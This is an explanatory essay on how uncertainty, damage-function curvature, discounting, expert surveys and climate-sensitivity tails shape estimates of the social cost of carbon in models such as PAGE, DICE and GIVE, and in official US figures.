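Dietz and colleagues measured these effects in PAGE2002 itself. They kept the equations and the Stern Review's discounting, with pure time preference of 0.1% and an *η* of 1, and calculated the total cost of climate change by four methods:

- They set all the uncertain inputs to their modes and ran the model once.
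- They set all the inputs to their means and ran it once.
- They ran 1,000 draws, averaged consumption across the draws and calculated the welfare that this average consumption would give. This is the utility of expected consumption.
- They ran 1,000 draws, calculated welfare separately in each and averaged the welfare. This is expected utility, the method that the Stern Review used.

They expressed each result as the immediate, permanent cut in everyone's consumption that would reduce welfare as much as climate change does. The calculation assumes that the percentage loss in 2200 continues forever. They repeated the calculation for a "high climate" scenario, in which warming causes soils, wetlands and thawing permafrost to release more greenhouse gas. The extra gas raises mean warming by 0.4°C in 2100 and 1.2°C in 2200.

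| Method | Baseline climate | Increase from the previous method (points) | High climate | Increase from the previous method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modes | 3.5% | – | 4.6% | – |
| All means | 8.0% | 4.5 | 11.0% | 6.4 |
| Expected consumption | 10.4% | 2.4 | 12.7% | 1.7 |
| Expected utility | 11.1% | 0.7 | 14.7% | 2.0 |

In both scenarios, the full method gives about three times the cost of a run with every input set to its mode. In the baseline scenario, the gap is 7.6 percentage points. Lopsided inputs account for 4.5 of these (about 60%), curved damages for 2.4 (about 30%), and risk aversion for the remaining 0.7. In the high-climate scenario, lopsided inputs again account for about 60% of the gap, but risk aversion contributes slightly more than curved damages.

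Lopsided inputs matter more in PAGE2002 than in the small example because the model has many of them and their effects multiply. Moving from modes to means raises climate sensitivity, non-economic losses and the damage exponent at once. The exponent has an especially strong effect. Before adaptation, damage at 5°C is 2.46 times the damage at 2.5°C when the exponent is at its mode of 1.3, and 3.40 times when it is at its mean. Averaging over the whole distribution of exponents gives 3.57 times, so most of the increase comes from moving the exponent from its mode to its mean.

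This also means the three parts are not completely independent causes. A higher exponent makes the damage function more curved, but the test includes its effect in the part for lopsided inputs. The split still fairly describes what each method adds in this order.

The discontinuity contributes to the second step because its formula has a kink at the threshold, below which the loss is zero. Mean baseline warming in 2100 is 3.9°C, so a run with that warming and the threshold at its mean of 5°C has no discontinuity loss. But in about a fifth of draws the threshold is below 3.9°C, so the average over draws includes some loss.

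Very steep damage functions have a similar effect. When Dietz and colleagues used the same exponent in every draw, the expected-utility cost was 5.4% with an exponent of 1, 10.4% with 2 and 33.3% with 3. Only about 7% of draws from the original distribution have an exponent above 2.5, but they add a good deal to the average.

### When a few draws decide the answer

The test probably understates risk aversion. PAGE2002 replaces a 20% chance of losing 10% of output with a certain loss of 2%, which removes part of the risk before the welfare calculation. An *η* of 1 also implies only mild risk aversion.

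With an *η* of 3 in the high-climate scenario, the cost is 1.3% by the expected-consumption method and 13.2% by the expected-utility method. The second figure is above the 95th percentile of the individual draws (5.3%), so a few disastrous draws determine almost all of it.

The 13.2% figure is fragile because it may depend a good deal on an arbitrary limit. Dietz and colleagues capped losses at 99% of world output so that they could not exceed all of it. They report that the cap affects only one or two draws in the high-climate scenario. But with an *η* of 3, losing 99% of consumption multiplies that year's utility term by 10,000, so even one such draw in a thousand can greatly change the average. A cap of 95% would reduce the factor to 400. The baseline results, which use an *η* of 1, do not have this problem.

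The gap between the average and a run at mean inputs is much larger in PAGE than the 12–15% that Nordhaus found in DICE-2016R2. Averaging over draws raised the total cost of climate change by 30% in PAGE2002, before accounting for risk aversion. In PAGE09, it doubled the carbon price, from about $50 at mean inputs to about $100.

Nordhaus had warned that sharp discontinuities could change his conclusion, and PAGE09 partly supports that warning. When Hope removed discontinuities from the model, the mean price fell from $106 to $79. Discontinuities can therefore explain at most about half the gap between the average and the run at mean inputs. The rest must come from the other uncertain inputs, including the discount rate, which Nordhaus did not vary at random.

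## How far uncertainty explains the rise in carbon cost estimates

Estimates of the social cost of carbon rose as random draws became standard, but modellers also changed their discount rates, their damage functions and whose dollars they counted in. Hope's work on PAGE helps separate these causes because he moved from the old version to the new one step by step and recorded the mean estimate after each change.

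### From PAGE2002 to PAGE09

The mean carbon price rose from $81 per tonne of CO2 in PAGE2002 to $106 in PAGE09. The increase was modest because much larger changes mostly offset one another.

| Change, in order | Mean after the change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| PAGE2002 with the Stern Review's inputs | $81 | – |
| Scenario A1B instead of A2 | $33 | ÷ 2.5 |
| Tonne emitted in 2010 instead of 2001 | $40 | × 1.2 |
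| Higher discount rates | $15 | ÷ 2.7 |
| Prices in 2005 dollars instead of 2000 dollars | $17 | × 1.1 |
| Damage valued by an average EU resident | $73 | × 4.3 |
| Other changes to the model | $56 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Less adaptation | $71 | × 1.3 |
| New climate sensitivity and response time | $106 | × 1.5 |

The largest factor is the choice of whose dollars the total is expressed in, which has nothing to do with climate. Both versions give extra weight to losses in poor regions, but PAGE2002 uses the dollars of someone with the world's average income, $8,063 a year, while PAGE09 uses those of someone with the average EU income, $28,400. The richer person would give up more dollars to avoid the same harm. The EU income is 3.5 times the world average, and raising 3.5 to the power of Hope's average *η*, 1.17, gives a 4.3-fold increase in the estimate. By the same method, the price is $166 for a US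 resident and $10 for someone in India or South East Asia.

The new scenario lowers the price mainly because it has 7 billion people in 2100 instead of 14 billion. When Hope changed the emissions alone, the mean fell only to $72. He explains in *Critical issues for the calculation of the social cost of CO2* (Hope, 2013) that researchers had come to consider the older population figures implausible.

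For discounting, drawing the input at random lowered the estimate, because the Stern Review had fixed pure time preference at 0.1%, the low end of Hope's new range. Putting the Review's discounting back into PAGE09 raises the mean to $291, again by a factor of 2.7, so the size of this effect hardly depends on the order in which the changes are made.

The first five changes lower the mean from $81 to $73. The increase comes from the last three, and uncertainty accounts for only part of it. The new distribution for climate sensitivity has a longer upper tail, but its mean is also higher (3.0°C instead of 2.8°C), and the climate responds faster, in 35 years on average instead of 50. Hope changed all of these at once, so the tail's share of the final factor is unknown. The random triggering of discontinuities, which gave PAGE09 its most extreme results, is among the "other changes", which together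 lowered the mean.

### The official American estimates

US agencies used to choose their own values for the cost of carbon emissions. One fuel-economy rule counted $2 per tonne of CO2 for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, while a 2008 energy rule used a range of $0–20. To replace these values, several agencies ran the DICE, PAGE and FUND models with common inputs and published the results in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010).

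The group drew climate sensitivity at random in all three models. PAGE and FUND also drew most of their other inputs at random, but DICE kept them fixed. For growth, population and emissions, the group used five scenarios with equal weight, and it held the discount rate constant at 2.5%, 3% or 5%. It ran 10,000 draws for each model and scenario, so the average at each discount rate comes from 150,000 results. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the averages in 2007 dollars were $35 at 2.5%, $21 at 3% and $5 at 5%. At 3%, one result in twenty was above $65.

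The Interagency Working Group later repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models but, according to its *Technical update of the social cost of carbon*, did not revisit its other modelling decisions. At a 3% discount rate, its value for a tonne emitted in 2050 rose from $45 to $71. The group had used random draws both times, so this 58% increase came from changes inside the models. After adjustment for inflation, the official value for 2020 emissions was $51.

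In 2017, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the government's method but did not propose a new estimate. They advised the government to treat uncertainty more fully and to split the calculation into four modules. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes these as socioeconomics, climate, damages and discounting.

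GIVE follows that advice. Rennert and colleagues randomly sample population, economic growth, emissions, the climate's response, sea level, and the effects of warming on deaths and farming. They fix the parameters for energy costs and coastal protection because the studies they relied on didn't report uncertainty for them. EPA then averaged the results from GIVE's damage functions with those from two alternatives, one built from local data and one from a survey of published estimates. The Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists EPA's figures at each discount rate.

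| Estimate | Mean per tonne of CO2 | Range | Discount rate | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency group, 2010 | $21 for 2010 emissions | 95th percentile of $65 | 3%, constant | Climate sensitivity; most other inputs in PAGE and FUND |
| GIVE, 2022 | $185 for 2020 emissions | $44–413 (5th to 95th percentile) | 2% in the near term | Growth, population, emissions, climate, sea level, two kinds of damage |
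| EPA, 2023 | $190 for 2020 emissions | $120–340 (means at 2.5% and 1.5%) | 2% in the near term | Inputs in all four modules |

The range given for EPA covers only the choice of discount rate. The spread across draws is wider, and EPA notes that this spread grows as the discount rate falls, because distant damage, which is more uncertain, then counts for more.

The 2010 exercise already used random draws, so introducing them cannot explain the later rise from $51 to $185. With a near-term discount rate of 3%, the GIVE model produces an estimate of $80, about 1.6 times the old official value. Lowering the rate to 2% multiplies the estimate by another 2.3, to $185.

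Rennert and colleagues also start from a single deterministic run of DICE-2016R, which gives $44, and change the model in steps. Replacing everything except the damage function, with a near-term discount rate of 3%, raises the estimate to $59. Using GIVE's damage functions raises it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2% raises it to $185. They attribute 74% of the increase to the discount rate. This share depends on measuring in dollars, which gives more weight to the last change because that change multiplies an already larger number. In proportional terms, the discount rate accounts for 58% of the rise and the other two steps for about 20% each.

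The step from $44 to $59 introduces random draws along with a new climate model, new projections and a different way of discounting, so the draws alone could have added more or less than $15.

### When random draws raise the estimate

The effect of random draws on the carbon price depends on how the harm from one extra tonne varies with the inputs. Suppose warming is proportional to climate sensitivity, *S*, and damage is proportional to warming raised to the power *n*. An extra tonne also adds warming in proportion to *S*, so the extra damage is proportional to

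*S*^(*n*−1) × *S* = *S*^*n*

The table shows how far the average over draws exceeds a single run at the most likely sensitivity, 3°C. In the symmetrical case, the probabilities for *S* are 25% for 2°C, 50% for 3°C and 25% for 4°C. In the lopsided case, as in the earlier example, they are 30% for 2°C, 50% for 3°C and 20% for 6°C.

| | Symmetrical | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Damage proportional to warming (*n* = 1) | 0% | 10% |
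| Damage proportional to warming squared (*n* = 2) | 6% | 43% |

A lopsided distribution and a curved damage function together have a much larger effect than either alone. The 43% falls to 18% when measured against a run at the mean of 3.3°C.

The 2010 results for DICE show how much uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the carbon price, because sensitivity was the only input drawn at random. A higher sensitivity gives a higher price, so the median price is what a single run at the median sensitivity of 3°C would produce. In the IMAGE scenario, at a 3% discount rate, the median is $31.60 and the mean is $35.80, or 13% more. Across all five scenarios, the mean exceeds the median by 11–15% at this rate, close to Nordhaus's 12–15% for a later version of DICE, and by 7–9% at a 5% rate.

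Even this gap comes from the lopsided distribution, not from curvature. In the IMAGE scenario, the price rises by about $13 per degree between sensitivities of 1.9°C and 3°C, but by only $7 per degree between 5.9°C and 7.1°C. This is probably because a very sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully, and discounting shrinks the late damage. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives about $37 for a run at the mean sensitivity of 3.5°C. Compared with that run, averaging over random draws would have lowered the estimate slightly, even though the damage function is quadratic.

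In PAGE, by contrast, the mean for the same scenario and discount rate is $39.50, which is 2.4 times the median of $16.50. But across all scenarios PAGE averages $30 and DICE $28, even though the standard deviation in PAGE is four times as large. FUND has the widest spread but the lowest average, $6. Its average is low partly because the model includes faster crop growth in CO2-rich air and assumes that richer societies are less vulnerable. Random draws can raise a model's mean far above its median, but differences between models depend at least as much on their damage functions.

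GIVE is closer to the case in which draws matter little. Deaths and energy costs rise in proportion to warming, and farm losses follow a series of straight lines. Rennert and colleagues draw the mortality effect from a symmetrical distribution and also sample symmetrically among low, central and high farm losses. Uncertainty about these effects should therefore add little to GIVE's mean. The skew in its results probably comes more from other inputs, including economic growth, which also changes the discount rate in each draw.

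Bilal and Stock describe a well-known 2014 model by Golosov and colleagues in which uncertainty about growth has no effect on the carbon price. Damage in the model is a share of output, so a richer future loses more dollars. But *η* is 1, so each dollar is worth proportionally less, and the two effects cancel.

The way modellers draw uncertain inputs can also inflate the average cost estimate. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022) note in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks* that modellers commonly draw inputs independently, even when they are physically linked, as climate sensitivity and ocean heat uptake are. This produces unrealistic combinations that exaggerate the probability of extreme warming and, where damage rises steeply with temperature, the average damage.

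### The wider literature

The average carbon cost estimate across many models has risen over time. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. For emissions around 2020, the mean is $132 per tonne of CO2 and the median is $39. The mean was $25 in studies published before 2008, $124 in those from 2008 to 2015, and $168 in later ones.

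Carbon cost estimates in the top tenth are more likely than the rest to come from studies that drew parameters at random. The odds are 2.9 times as high for damage parameters and 1.7 times as high for climate sensitivity. But the odds that a study included lasting damage to economic growth are 8.2 times as high. After controlling for other differences, Moore and colleagues found that several changes to model structure each raise the estimated cost by roughly half, and that giving more weight to losses among the poor more than doubles it. Discounting explains 25% of the variation they could account for, the choice of model 24%, and damage-function parameters only 6%.

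Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind these studies, who on the whole thought the published estimates were too low. The respondents attributed this to missing kinds of damage, high discount rates and too little variety in model structure. The team then trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict what the estimates would be under the model structures and discount rates the experts preferred. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283 and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $32–874.

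This raises the literature's mean by $151 without any new evidence about damage, which shows how much the estimates depend on modelling choices. But any errors the published models share carry over into the result, and the experts were judging a literature they had written themselves.

Some newer estimates are higher still. In the January 2026 revision of their guide, Bilal and Stock cite work by Bilal and Diego Känzig with values above $1,000 per tonne. Bilal and Stock attribute the upward trend to better measurement, particularly of lasting economic losses and a broader range of harms, and their explanation does not include random draws.

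### The official number since January 2025

The official number has also changed for political reasons. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that it was $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States, which the 2010 group had estimated at 7–23% of the world total.

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the interagency group and gave new instructions on the social cost of greenhouse gases, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). The memo ended the policy of keeping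 one estimate for the whole government.

The memo told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Where the law requires a figure, they must do the minimum and count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. According to Argus Media, the memo said such cases were expected to be "few to none", and gave as its reason that the uncertainties are "too great".

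Leaving climate damage out amounts to a carbon price of zero. Of the 2010 results, only FUND's give that value some support. In every scenario, at least a quarter of its draws at a 3% discount rate gave a negative cost. In DICE and PAGE, 99% of the draws at that rate gave a cost above $1 per tonne.

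## Expert judgement as the source of climate damage distributions

Much of the disagreement between DICE, PAGE and FUND comes from their damage functions. Dietz and colleagues note that studies of climate impacts become very sparse at around 4–5°C of warming, so researchers know more about the loss at 2.5°C than about how fast losses grow beyond it. Modellers estimate that growth using their own judgement or that of other experts.

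Even in the first version of DICE, most of the damage estimate came from judgement. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, trace how Nordhaus arrived at it. He began with an estimate that 3°C of warming would cost the United States 0.25% of its income. He raised this to 1% to allow for harms that are hard to measure, and then to 1.33% to make the figure global.

Researchers also use judgement where long records exist. The appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a study of long-term projections, describes a statistical model of economic growth. The researchers censored the model's outermost 1% tails because they contained implausibly rich and poor futures. They also surveyed experts on growth and emissions, using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities.

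### Nordhaus's interviews

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 people in depth about the economic effects of warming. Howard and Sylvan (2015), in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, classify them as ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists. The participants considered three cases: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave a best guess and 10th and 90th percentile estimates of the loss of world output, including harms without a market price.

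Eighteen people answered these questions. The table shows their average answers for the two cases that end in 2090, as a percentage of output.

| | 3°C, best guess | 3°C, high estimate | 6°C, best guess | 6°C, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0 | 22.0 | 38.5 | 65.0 |
| Environmental economists | 6.6 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 31.8 |
| Other social scientists, mainly mainstream economists | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
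| All 18 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 21.7 |

At 3°C, the natural scientists expected almost nine times the loss that the mainstream economists did. But in every column, the natural scientists' averages match the average of two respondents, one of whom expected a loss of 21% and the other 5%. The gap between the disciplines therefore seems to depend on very few people.

The overall average is just as sensitive. Two respondents, with best guesses of 21% and 16.3%, account for 58% of it, and the median is only 1.9%. When Nordhaus used the survey to build a damage distribution for DICE, he took a trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest answers. Trimming lowers the average best guess at 3°C from 3.6% to 1.8%. Roughgarden and Schneider object that trimming also removes every natural scientist's answers.

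Most participants agreed that the risk was lopsided. In 27 of the 36 sets of estimates for these two cases, the high estimate was further from the best guess than the low one. But they disagreed about how likely a disaster was. When asked for the chance that 3°C of warming would cut output by a quarter, their answers had an average of 4.8% and a median of 0.5%.

Roughgarden and Schneider put all 18 opinions into DICE. They fitted a curve to each person's three estimates, averaged the curves with equal weight and ran 1,000 draws. The original model's recommended carbon tax for 1995 was $5.24 per tonne of carbon ($1.43 per tonne of CO2). The draws gave a median tax of $23 per tonne of carbon, a mean of $40 and a 95th percentile of $193 ($6, $11 and $53 per tonne of CO2).

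They attribute about a third of the rise in the mean tax to the experts' higher average damage and the rest to non-linearities in the model. By that split, a single run at the experts' average damage would give a tax of about $17 per tonne of carbon, so averaging over draws more than doubles it. That increase is much larger than in Nordhaus's later exercise with DICE, probably because the 18 experts' disagreement produces a much wider damage distribution than the one he chose.

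### Two larger surveys

Howard and Sylvan wanted a broader sample than Nordhaus's hand-picked group. They invited 1,103 authors who had published on climate change in leading economics journals since 1994, and 365 completed the survey. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the average best guess was a loss of 10.2% of output and the median was 5.5%, almost three times the corresponding figures from 1994. On average, respondents put the chance of losing 25% or more at 22%, and the median was 10%.

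These answers measure different things. The 10.2% is an average of medians, and a median does not reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. A 22% chance of losing at least a quarter of output contributes at least 5.5 percentage points to the expected loss. A modeller who used only the best guesses would leave out much of what worried the respondents.

For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), Pindyck asked experts directly about extreme outcomes. In 2016 he emailed 6,833 researchers with highly cited work on climate change, most of them natural scientists. About 1,000 replied, and he used 534 of the responses. He asked for the probability that, without further climate policy, warming would reduce world output in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked how fast emissions would grow without new policy, and what growth rate would almost eliminate the chance of a 20% loss.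 Like Howard and Sylvan, he asked about the discount rate.

From the answers he calculated an average social cost of carbon:

average cost = present value of the output saved by preventing losses of 20% or more / discounted tonnes of CO2 cut to prevent them

Pindyck illustrates this with an imaginary expert who sees a 5% chance of losing 20% of output, a 4% chance of losing 50%, and otherwise smaller losses or none. The expected loss is about 5%. Eliminating the two worst outcomes lowers it to 2.3%, a benefit with a present value of $89 trillion. If preventing those outcomes requires emissions to shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, the discounted cut in emissions is 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the benefit by this cut gives a cost of $81 per tonne of CO2.

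The real respondents were more pessimistic. Curves fitted to their answers give about a 26% chance of losing at least 20% of output by 2066. The table gives the resulting cost per tonne of CO2 for two curves. Enormous losses are very unlikely under the gamma curve, but the Fréchet curve has a fat tail, which keeps such losses likely enough to affect the average greatly.

| Respondents | Number | Gamma curve | Fréchet curve |
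|---|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | $209 | $295 |
| Economists | 157 | $149 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | 307 | $200 | $270 |
| Those fairly or very confident in their probabilities | 230 | $108 | $138 |
| The same, with more outliers removed | 212 | $67 | $86 |

Both curves fit the answers about equally well, but the choice between them more than doubles the cost estimated from economists' answers. Each person gave only five probabilities, which provide little information about losses above 50%, so the estimated probabilities of those losses depend largely on the shape of the curve.

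The old split between disciplines is much smaller here. Among respondents with complete answers, economists' average estimate of the most likely loss in 2066 was 8.6%, and climate scientists' was 12.1%. Which group's answers imply a higher carbon cost depends on the method. When Pindyck calculated a cost for each person with the Fréchet curve and averaged the results, the cost was $326 for climate scientists and $203 for economists. When he pooled the probabilities first, as in the table, the cost was higher for economists. The pooled calculation also used each group's own average discount rate, which was lower for economists.

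Pindyck concludes that most experts' beliefs imply a cost well above the roughly $40 that the US government then used. The comparison is loose, because the government's figure is the harm from one extra tonne and his is an average over a very large cut in emissions. He also cautions that people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, that some may have exaggerated, and that non-economists may not have known what output includes. His background notes may also have steered people, since they suggested that emissions might grow by about 2% a year without new policy, and the average answer was 2.3%.

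### Scoring experts before pooling them

Using only the high-confidence experts in Pindyck's survey halves the estimate, but confident experts are not always accurate. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a method that tests experts' accuracy directly.

The analyst first writes calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile.

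The accuracy score measures how well the expert's actual record fits this pattern. If *s* is the share of true values in each of the four ranges, *p* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%) and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

*D* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst looks it up in a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by making every range suitably wide. The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to get that expert's weight.

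Suppose expert A gives narrow ranges and expert B gives wide ones.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four ranges | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 1, 10, 8, 1 |
| *D* | 9.30 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy score | 0.0256 | 0.974 |
| Information score | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.046 | 0.877 |
| Weight | 5% | 95% |

Seven of A's 20 ranges missed the true value, when only two should have. A's greater precision offsets little of this, because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. Many analysts also set a minimum accuracy score, often 0.05, and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

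The two experts then estimate the quantity of interest, such as the chance that 4°C of warming would cost more than 25% of world output. Expert A says 1% and expert B says 15%.

| Way of combining the answers | Pooled chance |
|---|---|
| Leave out B as an outlier | 1% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled so that probabilities add up to 100% | 4.1% |
| Equal weights | 8% |
| Cooke's weights | 14.3% |

The geometric mean is low because one expert's near-zero probability pulls the result down sharply. If the loss were 25%, the last three methods would add 1.0, 2.0 and 3.6 percentage points to expected damage. Scoring does not always raise the tail probability. If A had earned the 95% weight, the pooled chance would have been 1.7%.

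Pooling had a similar effect in the Nordhaus survey. When Roughgarden and Schneider averaged the experts' probabilities for 3°C of warming, the chance of losing more than 10% of output was above 10%. Averaging the experts' 90th-percentile estimates instead gives a loss of only 8.0%.

Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues used the scoring method in 2019 to estimate how much the melting Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2100. They consulted 22 specialists because computer models of ice sheets still predict poorly. For 2°C of warming, the pooled median was 26 cm and the 95th percentile was 81 cm. For 5°C, they were 51 cm and 178 cm.

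Ice specialists can be tested on recent measurements of ice. It is harder to test experts on economic damage at 4°C of warming, because nobody has seen a comparable case, and surveys on AI catastrophe face the same difficulty. An expert who knows last decade's crop yields well may still know little about economic collapse. Neither Pindyck nor Howard and Sylvan used calibration questions, so their averages weight careful and careless respondents equally.

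### The charge that the inputs are arbitrary

Pindyck ran his survey because he distrusts integrated assessment models. He argues that their damage functions lack a clear basis in theory or data, and that some inputs are arbitrary but strongly affect the results. A modeller who picks a damage exponent is already giving an expert opinion. Pindyck thinks a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge", so its output looks more precise than current knowledge justifies.

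PAGE's developers concede that the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which they based the model's discontinuity, had some evidence about the threshold temperature but almost none about the probability of a discontinuity or the size of the loss. This is why Dietz and colleagues called the equation a "genuine guesstimate", and why its ranges are so wide.

One defence of explicit guesses is that other people can check them. Because Hope published his ranges, Ackerman and colleagues could test what happens when probability shifts within them. Roughgarden and Schneider could likewise restore the answers that Nordhaus had trimmed. Such checks are useful for measuring how much a guess affects the results, but they can't establish whether it is right.

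A second reply is that policymakers still need some probabilities to make a decision. A government that sets a low carbon price, or none, is acting as if large losses were unlikely, even if it never states a probability. Dietz and colleagues accept that this argument has a limit, because cost-benefit analysis offers little guidance when people can barely put probabilities on the outcomes. The Stern Review reached that limit with its baseline and high-climate scenarios, which it reported without saying how likely each was.

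Pindyck accepts subjective probabilities, since his own method depends on them. He disagrees with the modellers about who should supply the probabilities and how much modelling should go with them. Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose keeping the models and using surveys to set their most uncertain inputs. Keeping the models lets researchers separate emissions, warming and damage, and test the climate part against temperature records. Pindyck's respondents combine all three in a single judgement, so nobody can tell whether a pessimist expects a hotter climate or a more fragile economy.

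Pindyck's simpler calculation also contains arbitrary choices, including the 20% threshold and a constant cost of cutting emissions. Under his formula for the growth of damage, the average loss for the full sample eventually exceeds 100% of world output, though only after about 700 years, when discounting leaves it with little present value. But his method makes the disagreement among experts easy to see, and he declines to name a single best figure.

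Surveys and models are also less independent than this dispute suggests. Pindyck accepts that some respondents may have taken their opinions from the models he criticises. Models have also drawn on survey answers as evidence. Howard and Sylvan point out that researchers still relied heavily on Nordhaus's 1994 survey two decades later, and that it provided one of the few damage estimates for extreme warming. A data point for 6°C in a review of climate damage may therefore be the average guess of 18 respondents.

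## Climate sensitivity and the weight of extreme outcomes

A guess about the damage at 6°C affects the carbon price only if 6°C is reasonably likely. How likely it is depends on emissions and climate sensitivity. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C, and for decades researchers could hardly narrow the range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. It did not adopt the current range of 2.5–4°C until 2021.

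The upper end of the range for climate sensitivity was harder to estimate than the lower end. In 2007 the IPCC wrote that values well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". Weitzman argued that such values could dominate the economic analysis.

### Why the upper tail is long

Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming puts more water vapour into the air and melts reflective ice, which causes further warming. If each degree of warming causes another *f* degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …), which adds up to

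*S* = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

If the feedback factor *f* is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.2 reduces sensitivity to 2°C, but raising it by 0.2 doubles sensitivity to 6°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a lopsided distribution of sensitivity, as Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker pointed out in 2007. From 2010, US agencies used a distribution of this form, cut off at 10°C.

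A small additional feedback raises climate sensitivity most when sensitivity is already high. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) uses an estimate that greenhouse gases escaping from warming soils and other natural stores add 0.067 to the feedback factor *f*. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C.

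By the same arithmetic, better evidence about *f* sharply reduces the chance of very high sensitivity. Suppose *f* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Sensitivity then has a two-thirds chance of lying between 2.3°C and 4.4°C, and a 6% chance of exceeding 6°C. Halving the standard deviation narrows the two-thirds range to 2.6–3.6°C and cuts the chance of exceeding 6°C to about 0.1%.

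### Averaging studies or combining evidence

Weitzman estimated the tail from 22 studies cited by the IPCC in 2007. He averaged their 95th percentiles, which gave 7°C, and put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 10°C at about 1%. After allowing for extra feedbacks, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

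Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that averaging the studies' upper limits gives small studies far too much influence. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and the average of their upper limits is 18 times the upper limit from the pooled data. Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He regarded the studies as rival models rather than repeated measurements from one correct model. He also wrote that he would still be disturbed if the chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C were 2% instead of 5%.

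*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) later narrowed the plausible range by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling in the last ice age is strong evidence against values above 4.5°C, because a planet that sensitive should have cooled more.

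Independent lines of evidence combine by multiplication. If each of three lines fits a sensitivity of 6°C only a third as well as it fits 3°C, together they fit 6°C one twenty-seventh as well. The combined case against 6°C is weaker if the lines share an error, so Sherwood and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on their assumptions. Their main calculation gives a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 95th percentile of 4.7°C.

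Newer studies disagree about whether that range is too high or too low. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper et al., 2024) finds that ice sheets amplified the cooling of the last ice age more than earlier work allowed for. Its best estimate is 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4–3.5°C. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) estimates about 4.5°C, which is above the IPCC's likely range. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) compares models with satellite measurements of the heat the Earth has gained since 2001. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C matched the measurements especially poorly. This makes low values less plausible but does not support a value as high as 4.5°C.

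### The dismal theorem

Data about ordinary outcomes provide little information about extreme ones. *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), a set of lecture slides, fits two curves to a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. One is a normal curve, which has a thin tail, and the other is a Pareto curve, which has a fat tail that shrinks only as a power of the sensitivity. The chance of a sensitivity above 10°C is less than one in a million with the normal curve and 1.4% with the Pareto curve.

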